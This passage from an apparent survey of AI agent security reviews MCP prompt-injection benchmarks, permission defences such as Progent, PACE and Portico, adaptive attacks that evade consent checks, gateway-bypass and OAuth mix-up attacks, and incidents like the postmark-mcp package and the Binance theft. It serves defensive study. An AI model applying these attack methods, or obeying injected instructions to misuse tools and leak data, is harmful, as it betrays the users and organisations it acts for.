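net resilient performance = task completion under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

On this measure, Qwen comes last with 36.3% and gpt-5.6-luna comes first with 54.5%, although nearly every attack during a call worked on it. A company that uses agents to move money should look at the two scores separately.

### MCP against direct function calls

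*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested whether MCP itself makes attacks easier. The study adapted 710 scenarios from AgentDojo and an older benchmark, added 137 new ones, and ran them on three models from 2024. For comparison, it also gave the same models the same tools through direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP.

The increase was 16.6 percentage points for instructions hidden in data, 23.7 for manipulated tool responses and 41.6 for attacks that spread from one server to another. (The paper's headline range of "23–41%" omits the smallest figure.) The cause is less clear, because the model receives its text from the host, and it is not obvious why the protocol should matter if the planted text is identical. The test client may have labelled or arranged tool results differently in the two conditions. If so, the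 client caused some of the increase that the paper attributes to the specification.

The proposed remedy, AttestMCP, is an optional extension to MCP. An authority such as a platform vendor signs a certificate listing what each server may do, and servers authenticate every message. The client marks text that came from a server and asks the user before data passes between servers. With AttestMCP, the overall attack success rate fell to 12.4%, and the checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

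Most of the protection against attacks between servers appears to come from isolation, which Maloyan and Namiot also measured separately:

| Data passing between servers | Attacks between servers that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP uses the middle setting by default, and the paper presents that setting's 87.4% completion rate as the tradeoff. However, the paper reports that 8.7% of attacks between servers succeed against AttestMCP, the same rate as under the strictest setting, which stopped about a third of legitimate tasks. The certificates may explain how AttestMCP matches that rate with the middle setting, but the paper does not show this. The figures also assume that users read every prompt carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot did not test attacks designed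 to get around AttestMCP. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to honest servers fetching hostile web pages, a case where certificates cannot help.

A later, narrower proposal, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), has a server publish a statement that an organisation has approved it and has the host keep a list of permitted tools, without changing any existing MCP message. The host rejected all 21,118 disguised tool names in two test categories. This tested the host's name comparison thoroughly and did not involve a model's judgement.

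### A policy that can only shrink

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the permission check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy lists permitted tools and the arguments they may receive, and the software blocks everything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For each change from a policy *P* to *P*′, a solver checks whether

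*P*′ ⊆ *P*

so that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. If so, the change takes effect at once. If not, someone has to approve it.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes three more tools, which need approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that writes the policy, permission to send email would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

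On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. These rates measure the benchmarks' own attacks, which predate Progent. An attacker who knew about Progent would try to make a policy expansion look like part of the task. Some expansions are legitimately part of the task, as with Alice's to-do list, and the solver cannot distinguish the two for the approver.

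### Checking the effect of each call

PACE, an October 2026 system by Li and colleagues, makes two checks just before a tool runs, when the exact arguments are known. The first traces how data reached the call and looks for a path from an untrusted or secret source to a harmful effect. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises, including the resource, the recipient and any budget.

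The team tested PACE and other defences on eight benchmarks. The table gives the AgentDojo results for whichever of three attack styles worked best, with task completion in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Progent | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% (62.6%) | 3.0% (57.8%) | 0.0% (59.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% (75.7%) | 61.5% (64.0%) | 5.1% (75.3%) |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% (73.8%) | 69.0% (62.9%) | 8.1% (72.1%) |

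Progent does far worse here than in its developers' tests. Since it blocks any call outside the policy, the successful attacks that used tools must have used calls that the policy allowed. Either the model wrote loose policies or the approver accepted changes that expanded them. Progent's settings range from refusing every expansion to accepting them all.

The absolute attack success rates deserve caution. Attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time on an undefended gpt-5.6-luna, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the tests of multi-agent CaMeL. These are different models, but a gap this large suggests that the test set-up matters too. The paper also appears to contain a copying error, because five consecutive figures for CaMeL on the PASB benchmark match those of an unrelated defence on ASB. Comparisons within the AgentDojo table are probably more reliable than any single number in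 it.

PACE lowered task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. In a smaller sample that the team used to study its parts, however, completion fell from 76.8% to 67.2% on AgentDojo and from 66.7% to 33.3% on AgentDyn. Results from this sample suggest that most of PACE's benefit comes from its simpler check, which compares effects with the request. That check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack in the sample and left completion at 64.6%. Tracing data paths alone also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 13.6% of its tasks.

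### Permissions that end with their purpose

Progent and PACE decide whether to allow a call, but an agent may also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents. Suppose an agent has to add a timeout option to one file and briefly needs a second. The paper's system, Portico, initially gives the agent access to the first file only. When the agent requests the second, Portico checks a written contract for the task and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works for that file alone. The handle stops working when the tests pass. Portico runs those tests itself, and the model cannot extend the permission by giving a reason in text.

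To measure what revocation adds, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a copy that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. The two performed alike until a permission was due to end. Portico then rejected all ten attempts to reuse it, while the copy accepted all ten. In six further cases, a live model received a planted instruction to reuse old access to write files, alter a code repository or contact an outside machine. None of these actions went through under Portico, but all six did under the copy.

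That result follows almost directly from the design, because software that has deleted a handle will reject it. The effect on agents' work is more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 under a fixed list of permissions. When they had no way to request more access, they completed only 21%. On real software projects, agents succeeded in all 42 cases without revocation but in only 31 with it, partly because some contracts ended access too early.

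The attacks followed scripts and did not adapt to Portico. In the main tests, the contract that set the permissions also defined what counted as a violation, so the absence of violations shows that Portico enforced its contracts but not that the contracts were right.

### Test cases written alongside the rules

The same difficulty affects *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which checks tools before installation and again during use. Ravindran and Deochake made eight malicious variants of real MCP servers, keeping the original descriptions, and added eight harmless tools. ToolGuardian collects evidence in four stages: the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a mock environment, and its source code. It then applies logical rules to the evidence to reach a decision.

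With the first three kinds of evidence, ToolGuardian rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 88%. But the scoring counts "admit with restrictions" as admission, and all eight harmless tools received that verdict. The other two malicious tools got through with a restriction or a warning, so users could learn very little from a restriction. When given the source code as well, ToolGuardian caught a seventh malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools can also run commands and capture the screen.

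At runtime, ToolGuardian judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. In one, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they send private records to an outside service. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about sequences from a version written in ordinary code, it missed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. They acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the software does what they intended. They report no tests against an attacker who changes tactics in response to ToolGuardian.

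In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) test software that blocks a call if it goes beyond the authority inherited from earlier steps, as when an agent with permission to check a calendar starts searching email. Of 1,248 constructed workflows, the software caught all 1,008 that it should have stopped. Its detection rate fell to 92.8% on plans that a language model had written without seeing the rules, still well above the 68.8% of the best alternative.

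### Attackers who study the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to suit it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter for a defence that consists of instructions to the model to verify who is asking for private information, ask the information's owner for consent, and wait for the answer. The agent leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks that the defence's developers had used to refine it.

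Shim and colleagues then designed three attacks that do not look like requests for information. One presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. Another asks the agent to tidy a list of true and false entries, and the entries it refuses to delete reveal which are true. The third makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another. Leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6% because the model did not detect that the consent procedure applied.

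The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, regardless of the model's reasoning. With FlowSeal in place, leakage stayed between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% with the best alternative. FlowSeal still uses a separate model to check whether an output reveals a protected record, and an attacker who studied FlowSeal would probably target that model first.

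Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks against PACE. They chose 30 AgentDojo pairs in which the attacker's goal went beyond the user's request. After each failure, a language model was given what the agent had done and which check had failed, then wrote new attack text, for up to 50 runs per pair. None of the 30 attacks succeeded with PACE. Without a defence, 21 succeeded, nine of them only after the search had rewritten the text.

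The agent attempted the forbidden call 157 times across 14 of the 30 pairs, and PACE blocked every attempt. In the other 16 pairs the agent never attempted it, so the lack of successful attacks there reflects the model's behaviour, not the permission check. The search also left out attacks that stay within the user's request. In 254 of AgentDojo's 629 pairs, the attacker's call passes PACE's authorisation check, and these pairs may be more promising targets. The same Qwen model wrote the attacks and ran the agent, and a stronger attack model might have found more.

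### From zero successes to an upper limit

Suppose each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still gives at least a 5% chance of seeing no successes is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Test with no successful attacks | *n* | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
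| Reuse of ended permissions under Portico | 10 | 25.9% |
| Direct prompt injection on Claude Desktop in MCPSecBench | 15 | 18.1% |
| Adaptive search against PACE | 30 | 9.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks on GPT-5.5 | 949 | 0.3% |

Li and colleagues give a limit of 11.4% for their 30 cases, using a slightly more cautious method. Repeating the same test does not lower the limit much. Portico had no violations in 85 runs of one test suite, but these were 17 scenarios repeated five times. With *n* = 17 the limit is 16.2%, compared with 3.5% if all 85 runs are counted as separate tests.

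Even a low rate may be too high if attacks take little effort. At Progent's 1.0%, an attacker who sends 100 independent attacks has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample, and an adaptive attacker looks for a different kind.

Unlike an experiment, a proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the real system matches its assumptions. Li and colleagues proved that one configuration of PACE cuts off the unsafe data paths in its model, but they ran all their experiments on another, which can restore a call that the path check has blocked. The full proof therefore doesn't cover the configuration that produced the published rates. Experiments can also reveal mistakes in a proof's assumptions. In the tests of *NOMOS*, whose rules pass a formal check before use, the same planted calendar event got through with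 both models because the compiled rule was weaker than the written policy.

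## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed systems

Security advisories and incident reports cover software people had already installed, whereas benchmarks use simulated accounts. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare: flaws in an official MCP server, a malicious email package, a dispute over how MCP starts local programs, a breach through an outside AI product, and the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Excessive or unchecked authority contributed to most of them, but the defences researchers have verified would have stopped only some.

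### Three flaws in the official Git server

Anthropic maintains a reference server that lets agents work with Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Other developers copy reference servers, so a mistake in one can spread. In June 2025, the security firm Cyata reported three flaws in the server. Anthropic fixed one in a September release and the other two in December. The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in January.

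One flaw was a missing permission check for the server's `--repository` option, which was meant to limit the server to one repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server never checked the paths in later tool calls against this limit, so an agent could work on any other repository that the server process could open. The repaired server resolves the permitted and requested paths, including symbolic links, and rejects calls outside the permitted repository.

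The second flaw was in `git_init`, a tool for creating repositories. NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* records that the tool accepted any path on the computer, so the server had no limit to enforce. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains that Anthropic removed the tool because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories.

The third was an ordinary software bug that would be dangerous even in a program without AI. The server passed arguments straight to Git's command line, where Git could treat a value as an option and overwrite a file, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The fix rejects values that look like options and checks that each remaining value refers to a real point in the project's history.

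Cyata demonstrated these attacks through prompt injection, and The Hacker News reports no attack on actual users. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, said that the flaws "work out of the box". That is true of tampering with files, but in Cyata's documented scenario for running an attacker's code, the agent also needed MCP's file server.

### A hidden copy of every email

Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), someone unconnected with the company uploaded an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` to npm on 15 September 2025, and a malicious version, 1.0.16, followed on 17 September. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the publisher had copied a legitimate project and added one line to send themselves a blind copy of every email.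 The firm Koi Security discovered the malicious package, and a public database of malicious software listed it on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

Postmark said in a statement that the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding the malicious line of code. According to ThaiCERT's dates, this took two days, so the version number suggested a longer history than the package had.

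The harm was real, but nobody has published how large it was. SC Media reports 1,500 downloads a week, but that doesn't show how many people sent email through the malicious version. ThaiCERT lists password-reset links among the messages at risk. Postmark denied any involvement and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

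The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* quotes researchers who criticised users for granting "god-mode permissions" to tools without auditing them. Auditing tools is sound advice, but "god-mode" doesn't describe this case very well, because a mail server needs permission to send email and adding a blind copy requires no further permission. The permission was too wide only because it allowed any recipient.

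### The dispute over local servers

MCP's STDIO transport connects a client to a server on the same computer. The client starts the server by running a command from its settings, and the two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output. The transport runs whatever command it receives, so if a product lets untrusted text into that command, an attacker can run a program with the client's privileges.

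The security firm OX Security reported this as a flaw in MCP itself. Anthropic declined to change the protocol, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic also replied that STDIO is a secure default and that developers must sanitize their own inputs. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, collects other projects' replies to OX.

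| Project | Reply | Who has to check the command |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, a framework for building agents | Authors of applications must validate untrusted input | The application's author |
| FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers | Not a vulnerability, because the specification calls for starting a program | Nobody named |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | A known issue with no fix planned soon | Nobody named |
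| Cursor, a code editor | By design, because the user must accept changes to the settings file | The user |

The blog's author considers these answers equivalent, but only Cursor's describes a protection in the product. Google comes close to admitting a problem in its answer. After OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to its security notes to use STDIO adapters "with caution", which does not change what the software does.

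VentureBeat calls both Anthropic's and OX's positions technically coherent. Anthropic's best argument is that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the problem down a layer. For example, if a client allowed only the Python interpreter, an attacker could supply a harmful Python script. OX replies that many thousands of developers will not all sanitize their inputs correctly, which is also true.

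A rule about where the command came from would avoid much of this disagreement. The client could store the exact command that the user approved and run a command *c* only if

*c* ∈ *Approved*

The client would not have to judge whether *c* is dangerous. The rule would still fail if the user approved a bad command, or if someone replaced the program that an approved command starts. Running local servers with minimal rights, as MCP's security guidance recommends, would limit the damage in both cases.

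### Vercel and an outside AI tool

In April 2026, attackers broke into internal systems at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications. They got in through Context.ai, a third-party AI tool they had already compromised, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). The breach exposed credentials, and cryptocurrency developers who used Vercel had to replace their access keys.

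Unlike the Git flaws, the Vercel breach was an actual leak through a connected product. The OECD attributes it to the compromised tool, not to a flaw in an agent protocol. The attackers got into Vercel through the tool, but that alone does not show which permission was too wide. Narrower access for the tool would have reduced what they could reach, whatever the original weakness in Context.ai.

### The Binance theft

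On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. The attackers began in June with a tampered software installer, and in September a fake recruiter persuaded an employee to download a malicious assignment. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of those devices they found a permission to deploy containers, packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container that launched the theft.

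Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps, including using an over-broad deployment permission, did not require a model. Segal also calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools. The Vercel breach raised much the same question six months earlier, although that tool belonged to another company.

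Binance's managers have since put more emphasis on permissions. Co-CEO Yi He said in late November that the company had given AI overly loose permissions, according to UDN's *AI 成為資安雙面刃 CZ 與何一談幣安駭客事件與產業防線*. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) focuses on employees' access to sensitive information, which the company had loosened while promoting AI. These are different problems, because restricting the AI tool would not help much if the employee's own account could reach the same systems.

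The AI tool's permissions probably mattered in the $6.3 billion hack, but nobody has shown how much. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported on 29 November that investigators had not yet established the final technical cause. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told UDN that the attackers forged signatures by exploiting a weakness in an Ethereum signing protocol. If he is right, the last step depended on a flaw that no AI permission rule would cover.

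Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Yi He's further measures include sandboxes, separate permissions for AI and round-the-clock monitoring of the code and information that employees upload. Binance also hired three outside security companies. Its acceptance of responsibility is the clearest of the five cases. "We take responsibility for it," co-CEO Richard Teng said in an interview quoted in Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). Binance covered its customers' losses.

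### Which checks would have helped

The table compares three defences: a solver-checked policy on tool calls, a model-checked specification, and a requirement for new approval whenever a tool's schema widens. The comparisons are judgements about what each defence could have done, since none of the reports describes a test of them.

| Failure | Kind | Verified policy | Checked specification | New approval |
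|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git server ignored its repository limit | Missing permission check | Mostly | No | No |
| `git_init` accepted any path | Permission too wide | Mostly | No | No |
| Git mistook values for options | Ordinary bug | Only with a rule for that case | No | No |
| `postmark-mcp` copied emails | Malicious code | No | No | No |
| STDIO ran untrusted commands | Disputed permission design | Only if it covered starting a server | Yes, if it led to a binding rule | Only if it covered the start command |
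| Vercel | Compromised outside tool | Unclear | No | No |
| Binance's AI tool | Permission too wide, by Yi He's account | Possibly | No | No |

A policy is most useful for the first two failures. Suppose a user limits the Git server to `/home/ana/project`, and a gateway policy allows only paths that begin with that text. In the last row below, `old` is a symbolic link to the payroll folder.

| Path in the call | Original server | Original server behind the policy | Repaired server |
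|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project` | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `/home/ana/payroll` | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| `/home/ana/project/old` | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

The policy misses the link because it checks only the text of the path, and any rule of that kind would do the same. A model of MCP would not have exposed the flaw either, because the protocol already requires servers to check their inputs and the fault lay in one server's code. A proof or a thorough test of that code could have revealed it.

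Any check on tool definitions would probably have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`, which needed only one line of server code. A gateway policy would have examined the arguments before the server added its own. A sandbox that let the server contact only the mail service would still have let the copied email out, provided it was sent with the original. Users who stayed on version 1.0.15 would have been safe until they updated. Limiting recipients at the mail service could have worked, because that service receives the finished message.

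Model checking could easily have found the STDIO problem, because a short trace breaks the rule above if the attacker can change the command and the client runs it without approval. The maintainers could still have replied, as they did, that the behaviour is intended. A counterexample counts as a defect only after someone decides that the rule belongs in the specification.

At Binance, an approval prompt on the infected computer would have been little use, because the attackers could have answered it themselves. A policy based on the user's identity would have treated the attackers as the employee, so it could have helped only by blocking that employee's AI tool from reaching other engineers' devices.

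### Which failures become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often permissions fail. Security firms, which benefit from publicity, found the Git flaws, the Postmark copy and the STDIO problem. Public advisories confirm the Git flaws, and Postmark confirmed the malicious package, but the firms' interest in publicity affects which products researchers examine and which numbers reach the headlines. For example, VentureBeat's figure of 200,000 servers measures exposure, not attacks.

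Severity scores can also mislead. The three Git flaws scored 8.8, 8.1 and 7.1 out of 10 under version 3 of the usual scoring system, but 6.5, 6.4 and 6.3 under version 4. The change of version alone moves all three from "high" to "medium". The flaw that caused the repository limit to be ignored is the clearest permission failure, yet it has the lowest score in both versions.

The usual disclosure process suits ordinary bugs better than design failures. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maintainers time to fix it before publishing. The flaw then gets a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Cyata's findings went through this process. But in its reply about STDIO, Google said there was no CVE, and maintainers who consider a behaviour intended have little reason to request one. CVE counts therefore tend to miss disputes over what a protocol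 should permit.

Actual misuse is harder to count than demonstrations, because researchers want to publish their demonstrations, while attackers and sometimes victims prefer to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee infected with malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason not to report it. If companies notice a share *q* of misuse and disclose a share *r* of what they notice, *N* cases produce about *qrN* public reports. Nobody knows either share for AI agents. Three reports would correspond to about six cases if both shares were 70%, but to 300 if both were 10%.

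Some kinds of misuse are also much easier to notice than others. The malicious line in `postmark-mcp` was in a package that anyone could download and read, and Binance's losses were too large to hide. If the operator of a remote mail server added the same line, outsiders could not inspect the code, and the emails would still arrive.

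## How MCP has changed its security rules

Tightening a rule in a protocol doesn't protect programs that still follow an older version. MCP's maintainers have published five revisions of the specification since November 2024. Software written for the latest, from July 2026, works with software written for the earlier four only if one side supports both the new revision and an older one. The maintainers released the July revision with a policy for retiring features gradually, which will govern how they deal with the next unsafe permission rule.

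### Five revisions

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no common framework for authorization. The maintainers added one based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, according to that revision's changelog. In the June 2025 changelog, they began requiring clients to name the server a token is for when requesting it, to stop hostile servers from collecting access tokens meant for other servers. In the November 2025 changelog, they added a way for clients to gain authority in smaller steps.

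| Revision | Authorization | Permissions and consent |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No common framework | No tool annotations |
| 2025-03-26 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Annotations for read-only and destructive tools |
| 2025-06-18 | Clients must name the server that a token is for | Servers can ask the user for information; new page of security advice |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients can request further scopes when a call needs them; a web document can identify a client | Servers can send the user to a web address to answer a question |
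| 2026-07-28 | Clients check who issued a login response and keep each issuer's credentials separate | Tool names in HTTP headers; servers put questions to the user only in reply to a request |

Most of the changes concern logins, while the rules for approving a single tool call have changed much less. Developers had filed five proposals for new annotations by March 2026, according to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), but the July changelog includes none of them.

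### A tool call without a session

Before July, a client on the web started by sending an `initialize` request. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request.

The July revision removed the handshake and the identifier, and the information from the handshake now travels with every request. On the web, a call to the file-conversion tool begins with these headers, and the JSON message follows:

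```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: file_to_text
```

The new revision also requires servers to wait for a request from the client before questioning a user, which earlier revisions only recommended, according to the Model Context Protocol's May announcement of the release candidate. If a question about deleting files appears, for example, something the user or the agent started must have led to it. The maintainers also removed the request that listed a client's long-running tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely decide which tasks belonged on the list.

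The new revision lets clients keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period that the server chooses. This saves traffic, but if a server wrongly marks one user's list as public, a shared cache may pass it to another user. A long period also delays the discovery of changes, because a client that compares each tool's definition with the approved one can't detect new changes by checking an old copy. Clients that rely on this check should fetch the list more often than the server suggests.

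### Checking who issued a login

A client that connects to many servers may also deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker can try to confuse it about which one it is talking to. This is a mix-up attack:

1. A hostile MCP server refers the client to an authorization server that the attacker runs. The client records that server as the issuer.
2. The attacker's authorization server redirects the user's browser to the login page of an honest company.
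3. The user agrees, and the honest company sends the client a code that it can exchange for an access token.
4. The client still expects a code from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.

The July revision adopts a defence from an existing internet standard. The login response can include a field called `iss`, which names its issuer, and the client must check it before using the code. The client continues only if

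(*iss* is absent) ∨ (*iss* = recorded issuer)

In the attack, `iss` names the honest company but the client's record names the attacker, so the client stops before step 4. The attacker cannot simply delete the field, because the response goes from the honest company to the client through the user's browser.

Authorization servers SHOULD include `iss` but don't have to, so users of a company that omits it remain exposed. The maintainers expect a future revision to make clients reject responses without the field. Recommending the field before requiring it is sensible, since an immediate requirement would have locked users out of every service that had not yet added it.

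A related rule covers the credentials a client receives when it registers. According to the Model Context Protocol's July changelog, the client must store them under the name of the authorization server that issued them, never use them with another authorization server, and register again if an MCP server switches to a different one. Without this rule, someone who took over an MCP server could point it at a new authorization server and wait for clients to send that server their old credentials.

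### Headers that disagree with the message

The `Mcp-Name` header lets a gateway block a tool without reading the message body. But the server runs the tool named in the body. If a dishonest client put `file_to_text` in the header and `send_email` in the body, the gateway would check `file_to_text` and the server would run `send_email`.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes a request's body to check that the values repeated in the headers, including the protocol version, match the body, and to reject the request if they don't. A server can also mark an argument, such as the region where a database query runs, for copying into a separate header. Clients must then copy it, and the server must reject a call if that header is missing or doesn't match the argument.

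If a call fails this check because the server has changed the tool's schema, the client should fetch the tool list again and retry. Retrying automatically is convenient, but it could accept a wider schema without the user's knowledge. A careful client would compare the new schema with the approved one before retrying.

The gateway depends on the server to make the comparison, but a server that also accepts older clients may not always do so. For example, pgEdge's database server checks these headers only on requests in the new format, according to its documentation. An attacker could send a request in the old format, add a harmless tool name as a header, and get past a gateway that trusts that header. According to Zuplo, which sells gateways, the specification advises gateways that enforce policy on headers to reject any version older than the comparison rule. This closes the gap but blocks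 every older client that connects through the gateway.

In their November 2026 roadmap, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers propose a single design for web and local connections, partly because headers and messages now contain some of the same information and servers have to check that they match.

### State that the client hands back

A server that answers a call with a question for the user can attach a piece of text called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the user's answer. Any copy of the server can then finish handling the call, because the text contains everything it needs.

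The client can also read and alter that text unless the server protects it. In an example from the blog post announcing the release candidate, a server asks whether to delete three files and includes state encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode into a step number and a list of three file names. A dishonest client could replace those names with others before returning the text. The example is only an illustration, but a server that copied it literally would have a serious flaw.

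A server can detect changes by adding a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute:

*t* = MAC(*k*, state ∥ user ∥ tool call ∥ expiry time)

Here *k* is a key that all copies of the server share, and ∥ means joining the parts. When the state comes back, the server recomputes *t* and rejects the request if the values differ. Including the user and the call prevents someone from reusing the state with a different user or call.

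The code does not stop a client from sending the same valid answer twice. CometAPI's migration guide advises against completing a purchase or deletion before returning the question, and recommends a unique key for each operation so that a retry can't repeat it. The copies of the server need some shared memory to recognise a used key, so a server that handles payments must still keep state even though the protocol is now stateless.

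### Extensions are off by default

The July revision also made optional extensions an official part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes three stages (experimental, beta and stable), and developers have to turn an extension on at every stage. If only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back to the core protocol or reject the request.

AttestMCP, the proposed extension that certifies what each server may do, would be useless against a hostile server if clients still connected to servers that didn't support it. Clients would have to refuse those connections, and few developers will do that while most servers lack the extension.

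Stable extensions change only when a new core revision comes out, and their behaviour depends on which core revision the two sides use. A security fix to an extension may therefore have to wait for the next core revision. If the two sides fall back to an older core revision, they also get the extension's older behaviour.

An extension usually keeps its name even when a change breaks compatibility, so an administrator who permits it by name permits both its old and new behaviour. Arcade describes an earlier rule under which the name changed too. Experimental and beta extensions can add a revision label, and a program that doesn't recognise the label should leave the extension off.

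### Three states and a twelve-month wait

SEP-2596 sets out how a core feature is removed from the Model Context Protocol. Under the final text, every feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. A Deprecated feature still works, but new software should not adopt it. A Removed feature is absent from the next revision but remains in the older documents that contained it.

Deprecating a feature requires a SEP with a reason, a migration path and a waiting period of at least twelve months, which starts when the deprecating revision is released. After that, the core maintainers can remove the feature in a later revision without another SEP, or leave it in place for years. The May announcement had instead called for a separate SEP for removal, and the official PHP kit's page, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, still describes one.

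The maintainers can shorten the wait between deprecation and removal to a minimum of ninety days for an active security risk. This is a flaw that has a published advisory or documented attacks and that nobody can mitigate in place.

The policy requires the main software kits, known as Tier 1 SDKs, to mark a deprecated feature in their next release, using whatever marker the programming language provides. They should also warn developers when a program uses the feature. Under the Model Context Protocol's tier rules, an SDK that consistently fails to pass on deprecations can lose its tier. No SDK has to drop a feature when the specification removes it, so removal does not disable the feature in software that people already use.

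Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists six entries and no removals so far. One is Roots, which a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in. The suggested replacements include tool arguments and server configuration. Configuration is safer for a security limit because injected text can influence tool arguments.

The registry also lists the original web transport, HTTP+SSE. MCP's release announcement gives developers a year to stop using it, but the registry and the final policy allow only three months from the date SEP-2596 became final. The policy's stated reason is that the maintainers had already been calling the transport deprecated for more than a year.

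### Tests before a rule becomes final

SEP-2484 applies to proposals that change the Model Context Protocol in ways another program can observe. Before such a proposal becomes final, the shared conformance suite must include a test scenario for it, and its reference implementation must pass that scenario. A separate file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, each with either a check or a documented reason for not having one. Tier 1 SDKs must pass all applicable tests, and an SDK that fails any of them continuously for four weeks can drop a tier.

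This should lead to clearer rules. The older requirement to "sanitize tool outputs" would have been hard to get approved under SEP-2484, because its author would have had to define a sanitized output precisely enough to test. But SEP-2484 is not retroactive, so that requirement can stay vague.

A test that only exchanges messages also cannot check whether some permission rules are followed. The right-hand column below is a judgement about four rules in the July specification.

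| Rule | Could a test detect a violation? |
|---|---|
| A server must reject a header that disagrees with the message | Yes, by sending a mismatched request |
| A client must check `iss` | Yes, by returning the wrong issuer and watching for the code |
| A client must not reuse credentials with another issuer | Yes, by switching the authorization server |
| A person should be able to refuse any tool call | No, because the refusal happens inside the host |

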